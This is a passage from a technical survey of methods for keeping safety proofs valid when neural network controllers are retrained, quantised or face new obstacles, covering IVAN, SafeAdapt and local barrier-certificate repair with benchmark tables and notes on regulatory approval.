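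The old proof for the region from −4 to 4 had three cases, and the 90% network passes all of them. Its next states lie between −3.9 and −0.3, between −0.3 and 0.3, and between 0.3 and 3.9. For the region from −4.9 to 4.9, checking the same cases finds a real counterexample at 4.9. The difference bound could not determine whether the network passes for this larger region.

IVAN also removes splits that barely improved the old bounds and gives priority to the kinds of split that helped most. In a small example by Ugare and colleagues, a proof from scratch required bounds for nine cases, including intermediate ones. Starting from the old final cases reduced this to five, and removing a poor split reduced it to three.

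They also proved a condition under which the old cases need no further splitting when only the last layer changes. The total change in that layer's weights must not exceed the old proof's margin divided by the size of the largest input the layer can receive, with a scaling factor for the property. As with the difference bound, a proof with a larger margin allows a larger change.

The table shows how many times faster IVAN was than a verifier that started again. A number below 1 means that it was slower.

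| Network | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights | Random 2% change to every weight | Random 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 9.5 | 3.1 | – | – |
| Handwritten digits, fully connected | 4.4 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 3.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Small photographs | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Small photographs, wider network | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Small photographs, deeper network | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

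IVAN saved the most time on hard problems, while many easy ones became slightly slower. The time for one hard problem fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7 because IVAN reduced the tree from 345 cases to 28. Ugare and colleagues point out that even the random 2% change alters a network more than quantisation, pruning or fine-tuning usually does. When the change was 10%, reusing the old cases mostly hindered verification.

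Researchers have since refined which cases to check. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes a successor to IVAN by Zhang and colleagues that ranks the old cases partly by how likely they are to contain a counterexample and uses the ranking to decide which ones to visit. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) defines such a ranking from a case's depth in the tree and how far its bound falls short of a proof, but uses it for new proofs. If the old network violated the property, the method in *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) first searches the case that held the old counterexample, since a slightly changed network may fail in the same place.

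*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reuse results between questions about the same network, but it does not help after retraining. The verifier stores combinations of active and inactive nodes that it has proved impossible and skips them in later questions, which made verification up to 1.9 times faster. In the running example, one such combination has the first node inactive and the second active. If retraining changed the first node to ReLU(−1.5 − x), that combination would occur at x = −1.2, and a verifier that skipped it could miss a counterexample.

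The stored combinations can still speed up a series of questions about the new network if each question narrows the inputs or the forbidden outputs of an earlier one. A search for the largest invariant region does not meet this condition directly, because shrinking the region also enlarges the set of forbidden next states. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) uses IVAN's technique of restarting from old cases, but it too applies the technique to repeated questions about a single network.

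Proof sharing, which Ugare and colleagues trace to 2022, reuses stored sets between different input regions of one network. That same year, they extended it to changed networks and called the extension proof transfer. Proof transfer works only with incomplete verifiers and only for certain changes to the input, such as altering a patch of an image.

### Certifying a range of weights before training

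*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) reverses the usual order of training and proof. The method first proves that every network whose weights lie within certain limits is safe. It then keeps all further training within those limits, so the original proof covers every version that training produces.

The proof uses interval arithmetic, but the intervals describe the weights instead of the state. To see how this works in the running example, write the network as

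u = a ReLU(1 − x) − b ReLU(−1 − x) − c

where a, b and c were all 1 in the old network. At x = −4 the nodes output 5 and 3, so u = 5a − 3b − c. To keep the next state from falling below −4, u must be at least 0.8. If a, b and c can move by up to p, q and r in either direction, the lowest possible u is 1 − 5p − 3q − r. The region from −4 to 4 is therefore invariant for every permitted network if

5p + 3q + r ≤ 0.2

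The other states in the region impose no tighter limit. Many choices of p, q and r satisfy this limit, and SafeAdapt looks for the one that maximizes the volume of the box of weights. Here that means 0.013 for a, 0.022 for b and 0.067 for c.

After each training step, a projection step in SafeAdapt moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest end. If training produced the 90% network, with all three weights at 0.9, the projection would return 0.987, 0.978 and 0.933. The 90% network is safe in this region, but the box excludes it because a box has to allow for the worst combination of changes. When all three weights are scaled together, most of the changes cancel out.

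SafeAdapt works with a finite set of states and actions. The network assigns a probability to each action, and the agent takes the most probable one. An engineer supplies a rule that marks an action as unsafe if it could cause an accident on the next step. In every state with at least one unsafe action, the method requires the total probability of the safe actions to exceed M/(1 + M), where M is the largest number of safe actions in any such state. If M is 2, the threshold is 2/3. In a state with two safe actions, at least one of them must then have a probability above 1/3, while the unsafe actions together have less than 1/3, so the agent chooses a safe action.

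The guarantee depends entirely on the rule that marks unsafe actions. Each state must also have at least one safe action, so the marked list is effectively a control envelope written as a table. For the car approaching a wall, the engineer would have to mark actions that lead to a lost state as well as those that cause a crash on the next step.

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid with holes in the ice. In Poisoned Apple, it collects safe apples and avoids poisoned ones on a five-by-five grid. They trained each agent on one layout, adapted it to another, and tested it on the old one. One comparison method, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old task but sets no firm limit on those changes. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

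| Result after adaptation | Unrestricted training | Elastic weight consolidation | SafeAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, old layout: risky states with a safe choice | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| Frozen Lake, old layout: runs without an accident | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| Frozen Lake, new layout: reward | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, old layout: risky states with a safe choice | 93% | 93% | 100% |
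| Poisoned Apple, old layout: runs without an accident | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Poisoned Apple, new layout: reward | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

In these tests, the limits barely reduced performance on the new layout. On larger frozen lakes, up to eight by eight, SafeAdapt stayed safe on the old layout but did slightly worse on the new one. The theorem does not guarantee that the box contains a network that does either task well, and interval bounds loosen as networks get deeper, which shrinks the box.

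The guarantee also covers only the old task. In Frozen Lake, the adapted agent provably avoids the old holes, but the proof does not cover the new ones. The method would suit a company that retrains a controller to save fuel on the same plant, but not one that retrains it because the plant has changed. Applying the method to physical controllers would require bounds over a continuous range of states as well as a range of weights. That was easy for three weights and one state variable, but Anisimov and colleagues leave continuous systems to future work.

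### Repairing a certificate function around a new obstacle

*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a case where a new, permanent obstacle appears in a region that the old barrier function marks as safe. The plant stays the same, and the network changes only if the repair requires it.

Suppose every state above 3 in the running example now counts as an accident. The old barrier function, B(x) = 4 − |x|, still marks 3.5 as safe. An engineer can keep it for states below 1 and use 3 − x for states from 1 upwards. From any state between 1 and 3, the next state lies between 0.2 and 2.6, so the old network remains safe and only the barrier function has to change.

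Lv and colleagues draw a box around the obstacle that by default extends two obstacle widths on each side. Outside the box, the old network and barrier function remain in use. Inside, they search for a local barrier function, starting by adapting a neural barrier function that worked elsewhere. They shift and stretch the new box to match the old one, and keep every layer of the function except the last. The barrier conditions are linear in the last layer's weights, so linear programming can find suitable values. They check the conditions on a grid of states, with extra margins to cover the states between grid points.

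If no suitable weights exist, a second stage also adjusts the network that controls the plant inside the box. A third stage retrains both the local network and the local barrier function from scratch. Finally, the method uses reachability analysis to find where the plant can enter and leave the box. It then checks that a state on the safe side of one barrier function always arrives on the safe side of the other. If this check succeeds, the two functions together prove safety for unlimited time.

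Lv and colleagues added five obstacles one after another to each of four test systems. The mountain car is an underpowered car that has to climb a hill.

| System | Repair for first obstacle | Repair for later obstacles | Full retraining for first obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 68 s | 14 to 15 s | 1,516 s |
| B2 | 50 s | 54 s, then 11 s each | 1,310 s |
| Mountain car | 322 s | 28 to 29 s | 1,114 s |
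| Pendulum | 932 s | 83 to 86 s | failed |

Full retraining also did not succeed within its two-hour limit for any later obstacle. The paper reports an average speed-up of 17.3 times, but this average covers only the three cases where full retraining succeeded, with speed-ups of about 22, 26 and 3.5 times.

The transfer step often failed for the first obstacle. On the mountain car and pendulum, the second stage failed too, so the method had to retrain locally. Repairs for later obstacles were faster because each repaired function became the template for the next. When Lv and colleagues kept using the original barrier function as the template on these two systems, the first two stages failed for all five obstacles. Every repair also failed when the box's margin around the obstacle was cut to 60% of its default. At 140%, the mountain car and pendulum needed local retraining again.

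The repaired systems avoided every obstacle in the simulations, though their average reward fell by 16.2%. A shield, which checks and corrects actions during operation, needs no repair but adds computing time to every run. With one obstacle on B1, the shield took 270 seconds over 200 runs, so the 68-second repair uses less computing time overall after about 50 runs. On the pendulum, this happens after about 130 runs. Repair therefore makes sense for an obstacle that will stay in place for many runs, such as a rockfall in a mine, but not for a brief one, such as a passing pedestrian.

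The method assumes that the plant's equations and the obstacle's position are correct. If there are several obstacles, the plant must not be able to jump from one repaired box into another in a single step. The number of grid points multiplies with each added state variable, and all four test systems are small. Until the repair finishes, the plant has no valid proof and needs a fallback, such as stopping.

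### Choosing a method and getting it approved

| Method | Change it allows | Guarantee | Cost of an update | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference bounds | Small change in output | The old region stays invariant if its slack is large enough | One comparison of the two networks | Networks on their own |
| IVAN | Any weights in the same architecture, but slow for large changes | The same as a new proof | 11% to 80% of the time for a new proof after quantisation | Image classifiers and single ACAS Xu advisories |
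| SafeAdapt | Any weights within certified limits | The old task stays safe throughout training | Moving weights back into range, after a larger initial analysis | Complete runs in two grid worlds |
| Local certificate repair | A new obstacle | Safety for unlimited time, including the new obstacle | 11 seconds to 16 minutes | Closed loops of four small systems |

Only local certificate repair has results for closed loops with continuous states. IVAN could help with a closed-loop proof that uses the two-part method, because checking a network against a proved control envelope is an open-loop problem. Ugare and colleagues did not test this combination. The time IVAN could save depends on the controller, since the cruise control check took only two minutes but the collision avoidance checks took hours.

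An authority would also have to review the methods differently. IVAN produces a complete proof for the new network and uses the old proof only to guide where it splits. A reviewer can assess the new proof on its own, although the verifier still has to be trustworthy.

A difference bound depends on the old proof, so the manufacturer has to keep that proof and the exact network it describes. The manufacturer also has to compare every new version with that original network. If ten updates each change the output by 0.03, each change is within a slack of 0.2, but together the updates could change the output by 0.3.

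With certified weight limits, most of the mathematical review would happen at the first approval. For each later version, a simple program could check that every weight is within its limits. A proof covering these limits might fit EASA's exception for verified parameter ranges or support a planned change to a medical device.

Local certificate repair creates the new barrier function only after the obstacle appears, so nobody can review the function in advance. The authority would have to approve the repair software and the fallback that operates while the software runs.

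Whichever method the manufacturer uses, an authority would probably still want new evidence about everything the proof leaves out. The 16.2% loss of reward after local repair, for example, would not appear in any safety proof.
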